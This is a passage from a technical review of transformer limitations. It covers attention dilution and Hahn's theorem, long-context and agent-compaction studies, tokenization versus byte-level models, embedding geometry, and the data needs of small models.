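Softmax attention provides a simple mechanism for context rot. Suppose one relevant key outscores each of the other N − 1 keys by a margin Δ, and the others all have the same score. The relevant token then gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}$$

With a margin of Δ = 10, e^Δ is about 22,026. The relevant token gets 0.96 of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 0.02 among 1,000,000, so the average then consists almost entirely of irrelevant values. To keep 0.96 of the weight among a million tokens, the margin must be about 16.9. Every tenfold increase in length adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the required margin.

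The required margin grows slowly with length, and a model can learn larger margins, but training on short texts does little to produce them. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, trained small transformers to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. The models had trouble with strings longer than those in training, although the task requires attention to only one symbol. They fixed this by multiplying all attention scores by log n for a string of length n. A margin of c becomes c ln n, and the attention weight becomes nᶜ/(nᶜ + n − 1). With c = 1, the weight is about half at any length, and with c = 2 it approaches 1 as n grows. The same change helped a translation model with sentences longer than those in its training data.

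### Hahn's theorem

Dilution also underlies a theorem about whole networks in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019), the preprint of the 2020 paper on parity. Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues list its assumptions in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. The network uses softmax attention, its position signals stay within fixed bounds, and its other steps are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that a change in a vector changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Under these assumptions, changing one symbol of an input of length n moves the output by at most a constant divided by n, written O(1/n). If the outputs for "yes" and "no" must also differ by some minimum gap, the only problems the network can solve at every length are trivial.

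Under these assumptions, attention scores differ by at most a fixed Δ, so by the dilution formula no token can get more than e^Δ/n of the weight. Changing one token therefore shifts the average at every other position by an amount at most proportional to 1/n. In the next layer, the changed token again has a weight of at most e^Δ/n, and the other tokens have each moved only slightly, so the total shift is still at most proportional to 1/n. The constant grows with every layer, but the number of layers is fixed, so the same limit holds for the final output.

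This constant determines whether the theorem matters at realistic lengths. With Δ = 10, it is about 22,000 for a single layer, so the theorem allows one symbol to change the output a great deal in a context of 20,000 tokens. It allows even larger changes in deeper networks.

Hahn proved a stricter limit for an idealized model in which each head attends only to its highest-scoring token. Fixing a small share of the input symbols in the right way can capture every head's attention, so that the output depends on only a constant number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is.

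There are several ways around the softmax theorem, each of which drops an assumption or accepts a tiny gap between outputs. Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that decides parity correctly at every length. For even n, its final score is 2 tanh(c)/n² above or below zero, where c is a constant they choose. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000004. Layer normalization, which transformers use to rescale each vector to a standard spread, can enlarge such a gap to any size, because rescaling without a lower limit is not Lipschitz-continuous. But practical versions add a small constant to prevent division by zero, and in Chiang and Cholak's experiments with this constant, errors still grew with length. Like Bhattamishra and colleagues, they couldn't train transformers to learn parity.

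### How many outputs a prompt can reach

A different limit comes from counting. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, start from the fact that computers store numbers with finite precision. If entries lie between −r and r, and the network can't distinguish values closer than ε, each entry has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values. A prompt of m vectors with d entries each therefore has at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable versions. When the model always picks the most likely next token, each version leads to one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible texts of n tokens, so some must be out of reach once

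$$n > m\cdot\frac{d\,\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}$$

Beyond this length, the share of texts that the model can produce shrinks by a factor of V with every further token. For example, if d = 1,000, each entry has 1,000 distinguishable values and V = 100,000, the limit is 600 output tokens per prompt vector.

To test the prediction, Meyer and colleagues froze small models and optimized one to five prompt vectors to make the model reproduce a chosen text. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped suddenly. This length grew in proportion to the number of vectors. It was greater for book passages than for random strings, presumably because a language model already predicts much of a normal sentence. The formula overestimated the limit for book passages by a factor of 8 to 20. A refined version, based on measurements of which vectors the models actually use, was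 too high by a factor of 5 to 11.

This counting argument has little bearing on ordinary use. It applies to any deterministic program, because there are far fewer 10-token prompts than 20-token texts. Almost all of the unreachable texts are also meaningless strings.

Meyer and colleagues have a second theorem, which limits the number of outputs a transformer can produce, even from prompts of unlimited length. It would mean that, beyond some length, there are texts a transformer can't copy. The theorem needs a stronger assumption about which prompts a model can't tell apart, and with the round numbers above, the length beyond which it guarantees failure is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ tokens. In their experiments, models that had learned to copy strings of up to 50 characters or tokens failed suddenly on longer ones. This is weak support for the theorem, because models often fail beyond the lengths they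 trained on for other reasons.

### Length or competition

To test whether length alone lowers accuracy, Du and colleagues hid the filler text from attention but kept its positions, so that the relevant text stayed far from the question. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 hidden tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputed this interpretation in November. In Liu's test, the context contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model must give the code. Filler of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence barely lowered accuracy, and Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96% of questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. When Liu hid the same filler, as Du and colleagues had done, accuracy fell to around 50%. Hiding filler leaves a long gap in the positions that doesn't occur in training, so the resulting drop in accuracy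 isn't a fair measure of the effect of length.

Replacing the filler with more sentences about secret codes reduced accuracy to 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu also measured how much attention the model paid to the correct sentence. Over 126,473 trials with five models, the amount of attention explained 35–58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the input length explained 2–8%.

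The competing sentences are weaker evidence for competition than these figures suggest. Many of them gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the text marked one code as correct. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 of these contradictory sentences on average, so even a perfect reader could only have guessed. Sentences about the codes of other things barely lowered accuracy, but Liu could measure their effect separately only up to about 2,000 tokens. In contexts without a contradiction, attention explained only 2–10% of the variation. Chroma's distractors are better evidence for competition, because a careful reader can rule them out.

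Qwen2.5-1.5B began to fail when the correct sentence received less than about 0.35 of the attention. By the dilution formula, keeping that share against 32,000 equal distractors takes a margin of about 9.8, and against a million it takes 13.2. A model that ignores neutral text at 32,000 tokens may therefore still lose accuracy at a million. Length may also hurt reasoning more than retrieval. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of visible neutral filler lowered the same model's accuracy by less than two points, but blank space of the same length lowered it from 59.1% to 36.0%.

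### Steps and training

A long task often has many steps that depend on one another. If each of H steps succeeds independently with probability r, all of them succeed with probability r^H. At 99% per step, that is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) argues that this compounding explains agents' failures better than context length does. One of its tasks was to follow a hidden chain of links with a tool that revealed one link at a time. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 67% of the time with 8, and 27% with 16.

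To separate the effect of the number of steps from that of input length, Mittal used other tasks and presented the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all at once in a single prompt. Success fell at nearly the same rate with the full history and the single prompt, and faster with the shortened history. If length had been the main cause, shortening the history should have slowed the decline.

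The models in this study were mostly from 2024, and the tasks were synthetic. Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks are also hard to follow, because they start from an average reliability of 0.61 per step and give 42% success after eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The formula r^H also doesn't describe work in which an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. With an agent that can run the code and try again, GPT 5.6 Sol solves 84.4% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified.

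Training makes a large difference to models of similar design. In Yen and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen3-30B scored 63.1% on recall at 64,000 tokens, while a version its developers updated in July 2025 scored 98.2%. The difference was in the training, so the transformer architecture can evidently do the task.

Training a model to follow instructions and reason can also make its long-context performance worse. Yen and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had this further training. The reasoning versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B did worse than their base models, by up to one standard deviation. One Qwen model listed cup swaps one by one until it ran out of tokens. On a market-forecasting task, gpt-oss-120B took a rule from two examples, that the answer equals the last number in the data, and applied it without checking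 the other examples. Raising the token limit for reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 brought no further gain.

A model's response tendencies can look like limits of its architecture. In Chroma's tests, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

### Working with short contexts instead

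If models use long contexts badly, a program can keep the context short. The most common method is compaction, in which the model writes a summary of its work when the context reaches a set length, and the program starts a new context with only the task and the summary. Belcak and colleagues tested how much compaction lowers accuracy on six agent benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. They limited the context to between 16,000 and 48,000 tokens in most tests, and to as few as 8,000 on the shorter tasks.

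Across all settings, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Opus, and between −3.3 and +4.4 for Sol. For each model, at most 5 of the 22 settings lost more than two points. The researchers also tried an extreme version, in which the agent took one action, updated its summary and discarded everything else:

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Best compaction setting | Compaction after every action |
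|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 command-line tasks, so Sol's loss of 3.3 points there amounts to three tasks. The column for the best setting overstates compaction's performance, because it reports the best result from several settings. More importantly, these tasks seldom needed long contexts. With the full history, the median run reached 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark, and the longest reached 200,000. The results show that compaction is safe for ordinary coding work, but they provide little evidence about histories of a million tokens.

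Belcak and colleagues also tested seven benchmarks with long inputs. The ordinary model received the whole input in its context, while the compacting agent received it as files that it could search and read in parts with command-line tools. The agent's scores differed from the ordinary model's by −0.4 to +40.0 points with Opus and by +1.0 to +30.9 with Sol. But most of these agents rarely or never compacted, so the gains came from selective reading, and the tests compare a model with tools to one without them. A search command can find a hidden sentence without reading the rest, and a short program can count words exactly.

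Mittal's agents performed worse with shortened histories, which seems to contradict these results. The likely reason for the difference is that an agent working on a software project can reopen a file if a summary omits a detail, whereas Mittal's agents had nowhere else to look up an earlier operation.

Belcak and colleagues describe a task on which compaction must eventually fail: an agent tosses a coin many times and later has to report the result of one particular toss. No summary of fixed size can hold all the results. They suggest that the program could save the full history in a file and let the agent search it, which works if the agent knows what to look for. It is less clear what the agent should search for when every part of the input contributes a little to the answer, as when it has to learn a chess player's style from hundreds of games.

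## What is lost when text is cut into tokens

Kiruluta's second criticism is that cutting text into tokens destroys its continuity. This combines three complaints that need separate answers. One is that language is continuous but tokens are discrete. Another is that the tokenizer, the program that divides the text, cuts it in arbitrary places. The third is that images, sound and video are continuous signals, which a transformer can only process in pieces.

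The complaint about continuity is weak for written text. A text file is a string of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and no byte lies halfway between "a" and "b". A tokenizer groups these bytes and can restore them exactly. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that reversible tokenization preserves the total information and only changes how many units carry it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a view closer to Kiruluta's, that language is a lossy compression of a continuous space of concepts. Even if that is right, the loss occurs when someone puts a thought into words, before any tokenizer runs.

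### How a tokenizer is built

The complaint about arbitrary cuts has more to it. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary. The method finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, replaces it everywhere in the sample, and counts again. Suppose the sample is "sat sat sat cat cat mat" and the method merges only within words:

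| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 6 | s·at, c·at, m·at |
| 2 | s + at | 3 | sat, c·at, m·at |
| 3 | c + at | 2 | sat, cat, m·at |

If the process stops here, "sat" is one token, "mat" is two, and "cats" becomes "cat" plus "s". The model receives only each token's number, such as 257 for "sat" and 258 for "cat". These numbers don't show that both words end in "at".

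Real vocabularies usually have 30,000 to 300,000 entries. The merges are based on frequency, so the cuts don't always fall between meaningful parts of words. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes an alternative called unigram tokenization, whose tokens match word structure better. Few developers use it because it is harder and more expensive to implement.

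A cut can also depend on text that comes later. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Hello Wor!", where a typical tokenizer cuts after "Wor", and "Hello World!", where it does not. A prompt that stops in the middle of a word can therefore end in a token that rarely preceded the intended continuation in training, and the model may respond oddly.

### Errors that come from the cuts

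To count the t's in "sat cat", a model with the toy vocabulary must have learned that tokens 257 and 258 each contain one t. Models pick up much of this knowledge indirectly, but not reliably. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) compares two models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text, one with Llama 3's tokenizer and one that read bytes. On CUTE, a test of handling letters and words, the tokenized model scored 1.1% at spelling out words and the byte model scored 99.9%. At deciding whether a word contains a given letter, the tokenized model scored 0% and the byte model 55.9%.

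More data did not solve this. Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much text, still scored 0% on the letter question. The extra data did help with misspelt and garbled text, where Llama 3.1 matched the byte model. Reading bytes does not fully solve the problem either, since the byte model correctly swapped two letters in a word only 11.5% of the time.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap between tokenized and byte models on CUTE. The tokenized models scored 69.9% with 200 million parameters and 80.8% with 3 billion, while the byte models scored above 99% at every size. The tokenized models far outscored Pagnoni and colleagues' larger one, so the two teams probably ran the test differently.

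Tokenization can also obscure place value in numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 999 is one token, while 1000 is "100" followed by "0". Here the token "100" stands for a hundred tens, and the model has to work out its value from the number of digits that follow. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) lists arithmetic among the abilities that researchers have studied in connection with tokenizers. Giving each digit its own token, as Llama 2's tokenizer does, avoids this uneven grouping but makes sequences longer. A model that can run code can use it for arithmetic and letter counting instead.

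Text in other languages often needs more tokens than the same content in English. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi character takes three, so the greeting "नमस्ते" takes 18 bytes, compared with 5 for "hello". Byte-pair encoding shortens this only if the sample contains enough Hindi to produce the necessary merges, and Minixhofer and colleagues note that vocabularies tend to favour English. If a text needs three times as many tokens, it costs three times as much at a fixed price per token and fills three times as much of the context window, and attention has to score nine times as many pairs.

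Tokenization may also reduce accuracy. When Pagnoni and colleagues tested translation into English, the byte model scored 12.7 on Bengali and the tokenized model 4.7. On Georgian the scores were 7.4 and 1.7, but on German they were nearly equal. The byte model was worse at translating from English into Thai and Vietnamese. Using bytes also introduces a bias, since UTF-8 encodes some scripts in longer sequences than others. *The Right Byte First* (2026) describes two ways to reduce this bias: setting a separate compression target for each script, and removing the fixed bits that UTF-8 puts in every three-byte character.

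Some vocabulary entries are hardly usable because training barely adjusts their embeddings. This can happen when a string is common in the sample used to build the tokenizer but nearly absent from the text used to train the model. Land and Bartolo's 2024 tool Magikarp finds such tokens from their embeddings and then confirms them by prompting the model. It confirmed 97 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, according to Quemy's *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026). Newer models still have untrained entries. GLM-4.7 has 485 embeddings close to zero, 128 of them exactly zero. These entries cause problems only if they appear in a user's text, and a developer can remove them.

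### The cost of reading bytes instead

A model that reads bytes needs no learned vocabulary, but it has to process longer sequences. The average token is 3.7 bytes long with Llama 2's tokenizer and 4.4 with Llama 3's. At four bytes per token, a sequence of bytes is four times as long as the same text in tokens, so attention has to score 16 times as many pairs.

Total computation rises less than 16-fold because the work outside attention grows only fourfold. In the earlier example of a model 4,096 numbers wide, reading bytes multiplies prefill computation by about 4.2 for a 1,000-token text and by about 12 for a 100,000-token text. The KV cache becomes four times as large, so MiniMax M2.7 would need about 102 GB for the longer text instead of 25 GB. Pagnoni and colleagues say that feed-forward layers, not attention, account for most of the computation in large byte models. That holds at their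 context lengths of about 16,000 bytes, but not for long inputs.

*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more compute models need to train on bytes than on tokens. It compared models by bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text, where lower is better. Byte models needed 7.9 times as much compute as tokenized ones to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. The paper projects that the gap will close at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than six times the most compute used in its experiments.

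Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their byte models beat tokenized models with the same number of parameters but lost to them at equal training compute. Much of the byte models' advantage seems to come from doing more computation on each piece of text, since running a tokenized model's layers four times made up most of the difference.

Byte models also seem to build something like tokens internally. When Wang and colleagues had a byte model copy words written without spaces, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words. The researchers then merged about four bytes into each vector in 7 of the model's 28 layers, without retraining, and accuracy stayed close to the original model's.

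Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, which makes it a less neutral measure for these comparisons. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this with untrained models that give every vocabulary entry the same probability. An untrained byte model needs log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and 4.4 bytes per token, as in Llama 3, an untrained model needs about 17 bits per token, or 3.9 bits per byte. The tokenizer alone halves the score before any training. In 85 trained models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, bits per byte predicted results on four benchmarks poorly, with a correlation of −0.30 at best. Task scores are therefore better evidence for comparing bytes with tokens.

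### Models that group bytes for themselves

To reduce the computation that long byte sequences require, a model can group bytes into chunks and run its large network once per chunk, while small networks at either end handle the individual bytes. Cutting after every fourth or sixth byte is simple, but *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) notes that this often splits meaningful units.

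Pagnoni and colleagues' Byte Latent Transformer splits text where the next byte is hard to predict. A small byte model estimates the next byte's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, and a new chunk starts where the entropy exceeds a threshold or jumps. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" and the first "e" are hard to predict and the rest is easy, so "G" forms one chunk and everything after it forms another. This concentrates the large network's computation on the bytes that are hard to predict.

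H-Net, by Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns the boundaries together with the rest of the model. It computes two vectors q and k for each byte and compares q with the k of the byte before:

$$p_t=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\cos(q_t,k_{t-1})\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A new chunk starts when p is at least 0.5, meaning the vectors are at right angles or further apart. Training can't gradually adjust a yes-or-no cut, so H-Net blends the output of an uncertain chunk with that of the chunk before it. An extra term in the training objective steers the average chunk length towards a target. H-Net can also repeat the process to group chunks into larger ones.

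Each row of the table compares two models with equal compute. The scores are average accuracy on each team's own set of benchmarks, so scores from different teams are not comparable.

| Byte model | How it groups bytes | Tokenized model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer (Lee and colleagues) | No grouping | 46.2% | 41.7% |
| Plain transformer (Hwang and colleagues) | No grouping | 53.3% | 44.1% |
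| Byte Latent Transformer, 8 billion parameters | By entropy | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| H-Net, cuts at spaces | After each word | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one level | Learned | 55.5% | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two levels | Learned | 55.5% | 58.2% |

Grouping clearly closes the gap, but the evidence for learned boundaries is weaker. On English, the version of H-Net that cuts at spaces did better than the one with a single level of learned boundaries. Learning should matter more in languages written without spaces between words, and on a Chinese reasoning test H-Net scored 66.3% against 59.9% for a tokenized model. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the Byte Latent Transformer's entropy threshold for the tests in which it had a small lead. This improved its scores but made the large network run more often.

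Work in 2026 has refined these designs. *SOMBRERO* (2026) found that H-Net's boundaries matched poorly with the bytes that are hard to predict. Blending at the level of single bytes improved the match and lowered H-Net's score from 0.670 to 0.657 bits per byte, where lower is better. Both versions read bytes, so differences in vocabulary do not affect the comparison. Dang (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, adapts the compression target during training, which made training more stable. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) modifies a similar design so that the model can output several bytes per step.

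It is still unclear from these comparisons how well byte models handle long inputs, because the main ones used contexts of about 8,000 to 16,000 bytes, or a few thousand tokens. Byte models could in principle have an advantage on long inputs, because a developer can freely choose the average chunk length. With eight-byte chunks, the large network has a quarter as many pairs to score as with four-byte tokens. Pagnoni and colleagues' models with eight-byte chunks performed worse than models with Llama 2's tokenizer at 1 billion parameters, but better at 7 billion.

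As of December 2025, all leading language models still used tokens, according to Minixhofer and colleagues. They suspect that models that read raw bytes can't keep up because developers train them from scratch, while the data and training methods for tokenized models improve quickly. They made their byte model, Bolmo, by converting the tokenized Olmo 3 7B with 39.3 billion tokens of further training, less than 1% of a typical training run. Bolmo beat Olmo 3 by a wide margin on questions about individual characters in text and stayed competitive on standard benchmarks.

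### Whether embeddings form a smooth space

A language model represents each discrete token as an embedding, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and training tends to put related tokens near one another. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that different models arrange their tokens so similarly that the team could convert a vector that steers one model's behaviour for use in another.

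Many researchers assume that token embeddings lie on a manifold, a shape that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a ball. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this assumption by counting the neighbours of every token in four models. The number of evenly spread points within a distance r of a given point grows as r² on a flat sheet and as r³ in a solid block, so the slope of the count on a log-log chart gives the dimension. The paper rejects the hypothesis at tokens where this slope changes by more than chance would explain.

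| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

About one token in a thousand fails the test in each model, but a single failure is enough to reject a global manifold. Passing the test doesn't prove smoothness, because the test can only reject it. Many of the tokens that fail are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth but very sharply curved surface could produce the same rejections.

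The team's broader evidence, that the dimension varies widely from token to token, has not held up well. Quemy showed in August 2026 that a small group of very short embeddings distorts the measurement. Two unrelated embeddings of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 away from a point near the origin. The nearest neighbours of most tokens are therefore the same few short embeddings, all at nearly equal distances, which leads the method to estimate a very high dimension. On a sample of 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings lowered the median dimension from 507 to 41. The formal rejections fell only from three to two, and Quemy does not explain them.

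The embedding space therefore seems to be mostly regular, with a few irregular points. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that small neighbourhoods are smooth, not necessarily the whole space, which fits this picture. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers, and prove that under certain conditions the irregularities carry through to the output. They did not test the prediction on actual answers.

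### When nearby sequences collapse together

Another result suggests that transformers are in one sense too continuous. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) studied transformers with compact positional encoding, where the position signals stay within fixed bounds. They proved that for any tolerance ε there is a share δ such that changing at most that share of the tokens, while keeping the last token the same, shifts the output probabilities by at most ε. The share depends on the model but not on the length of the text.

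Hahn's theorem is similar, but it covers networks in which every token attends to the whole input. In a text generator, the first tokens attend to very few others, so changing one can strongly affect its neighbours. Pasten and colleagues showed that only a small fraction of positions can be strongly affected, and that later positions outweigh them in each layer.

One consequence concerns a sequence of zeros, and another in which 1s appear after ever longer runs of zeros:

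0000000000… and 1010010001…

The two sequences differ in infinitely many places, but the share of places where they differ shrinks towards zero as they get longer. When the sequences are long enough, the model must therefore give nearly the same probabilities for both, so no single transformer of this type can keep predicting both correctly with a fixed margin of confidence. The same argument shows that no such transformer can learn every repeating pattern.

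In one experiment, the researchers changed a single symbol in a prompt of 190 zeros, and every model still predicted another zero. This is weak evidence of a fault, because zero remains a sensible guess. A test on code gave stronger evidence. The researchers replaced one token in each of 100 Python functions to create a syntax error, which changed the correct answer to "Does this compile?" Llama 3 8B changed its answer in 21% of cases and phi-4 in none. Larger versions of Gemma 3 were more sensitive than smaller ones, so these failures on short programs are probably better evidence about particular models than about the theorem.

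In code, a single token should sometimes change everything, so adding more continuity would not help. The ways around the theorem instead make the model more sensitive. One is to multiply attention scores by log n, as Chiang and Cholak did. Another is to let the model write more intermediate steps as the input grows, though the power of that method is still unproved in this setting. A model can also learn more sequences if its margin of confidence can shrink with length.

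### Images, sound and video

Kiruluta's objection is strongest for signals that vary continuously in space or time. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The patches are often 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 tokens for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) describes this as a recurring workaround, in which the transformer processes "a discretised approximation of a continuous input". Even V-JEPA 2, a video model from a line of research meant to move beyond token prediction, cuts its input into patches.

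Cutting an image into patches loses less than the word "token" suggests. The model multiplies a patch's pixel values by a matrix to get its embedding, without rounding them to an entry in a finite vocabulary, so similar patches get similar embeddings from the start. The camera has already divided the scene into pixels. Rounding does happen in systems that generate images or sound by choosing from a fixed list of codes, but not in models that generate continuous vectors.

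Patches create a length problem. Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs of patches. At one frame per second and 196 patches per frame, an hour of video comes to about 706,000 tokens, nearly as many as *War and Peace*.

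## Weak built-in assumptions and the need for data

A transformer has to learn from examples which patches of an image are next to each other. Kiruluta's third criticism is the more general one that transformers have a weak inductive bias. Kiruluta blames this for their need for data, invented facts, failures on long contexts, and brittleness when inputs differ from the training data. The need for data is well documented, at least on small datasets. Kiruluta gives no data for the other three claims, of which the one about long contexts holds up best.

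### What an architecture takes for granted

Many different functions fit the same training examples and disagree about new inputs, and a network's inductive bias favours some of them over others.

A convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, computes each output from a small neighbourhood. For a sequence x and a neighbourhood of three elements, the output at position t is

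$$y_t=w_0x_t+w_1x_{t-1}+w_2x_{t-2}$$

A convolution with a filter of width three uses the same three weights at every position. A layer with a separate weight for each pair of positions would need a million weights for a sequence of 1,000 elements. Convolution assumes that neighbours matter most and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner of a picture can therefore detect it in every other corner.

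A recurrent network rewrites a fixed-size state at each token. This design builds in the assumptions that order matters and that a summary of the past is enough. Information from a token 1,000 steps ago has gone through 1,000 updates, so recent tokens usually have more influence.

Attention without position signals treats the tokens it can see as a set. In the worked example of "The cat sat", swapping "The" and "cat" would leave the output for "sat" at (3.3, 9.1). The output of a text generator with several layers can still depend on word order, because tokens can't attend to later ones. The vector for "cat" can draw on "The" in "The cat sat" but not in "cat The sat", and from the second layer on, this difference can affect the output for "sat".

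A transformer has some built-in assumptions, but none of them specify in advance which tokens matter. It applies the same matrices at every position, as convolution does. It moves information between tokens by matching queries with keys, which favours solutions that look something up in the earlier text. Each layer adjusts a token's vector instead of replacing it, and the position signals add a notion of distance.

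A network with weak built-in assumptions may well be able to do a task, but it needs more examples to find the right weights. Limited expressive power is a different problem, where no setting of the weights can do the task.

### The Vision Transformer

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared transformers with convolutional networks on images. They trained both on datasets of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million images and measured how often each model named the right category on ImageNet, a standard test. After training on the smallest dataset, the transformers scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size, and a large transformer scored lower than a smaller one (76.5% against 77.9%). After training on the largest dataset, the best transformer scored 88.6%, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network, and used only about a quarter as much computing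 time.

Later work made the result less clear-cut. Within months, Touvron and colleagues trained the smaller transformer on the 1.3 million images alone and reached 83.1%, mainly by cropping, mixing and distorting the pictures during training. Distorted copies teach the network that a cropped cat is still a cat, so the data supplies some of what convolution has built in. In 2023, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on billions of images, with as much computation as the largest Vision Transformers had used. Their best model matched the transformers at 90.4%. With that much data, the built-in assumption about neighbours made little difference.

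### Words heard and tokens read

The amount of text that language models train on is usually compared with the amount of language a child hears. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest in training language models on little text, calculate that DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla saw 1.4 trillion words. That is over 10,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard, which puts the child's total below 140 million. Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The largest training run that *Olmo Hybrid* lists among recent hybrid models used 36 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, this is about 28 trillion words, or nearly 200,000 times 140 million.

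The ratio exaggerates how badly transformers learn, because a model also picks up dozens of languages, several programming languages and far more facts than any child knows. It leaves out the child's other input, such as sight, touch and people who respond.

BabyLM makes the comparison fairer by limiting the training text to 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 round, in which competitors could go through their text at most ten times. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks scored 58.3 on average, compared with 49.1 for a transformer of GPT-2's design trained in the ordinary way. The winner was trained to fill in hidden words, and its training adjusted which words to hide according to how hard they were to predict. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat the baselines.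 The best baseline scored 63.0 and was a version of GPT-BERT, a transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in gaps. The official winner, a diffusion model that also learns by filling in hidden words, scored 58.4.

Much of the need for data at this scale thus comes from the training objective. Models seem to learn less from a small text by predicting only the next word than by filling in gaps. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports similar evidence from a Chinese version of the contest, where the two best systems read text in both directions.

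How close these models come to people depends on the test. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence, such as "The cats sit", a higher probability than a version with one grammatical error, such as "The cats sits". When Warstadt and colleagues introduced the test in 2020, people scored 88.6%, and a large version of GPT-2, trained on about 40 GB of web text, scored 81.5%. By May 2026, the best English entry trained on about 100 million words, or well under 1 GB, had reached 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). On GLUE, which tests inference and reading comprehension, Charpentier and colleagues found that the 2025 models still fell short of human scores. Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at grasping what a speaker implies.

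Models trained on little text also don't reliably learn from their context. For this reason, Charpentier and colleagues decided against running the GLUE tasks by prompting alone, with no extra training for each task. They cite research in which the attention heads responsible for learning from context formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ten training passes through 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens.

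### General methods and scarce data

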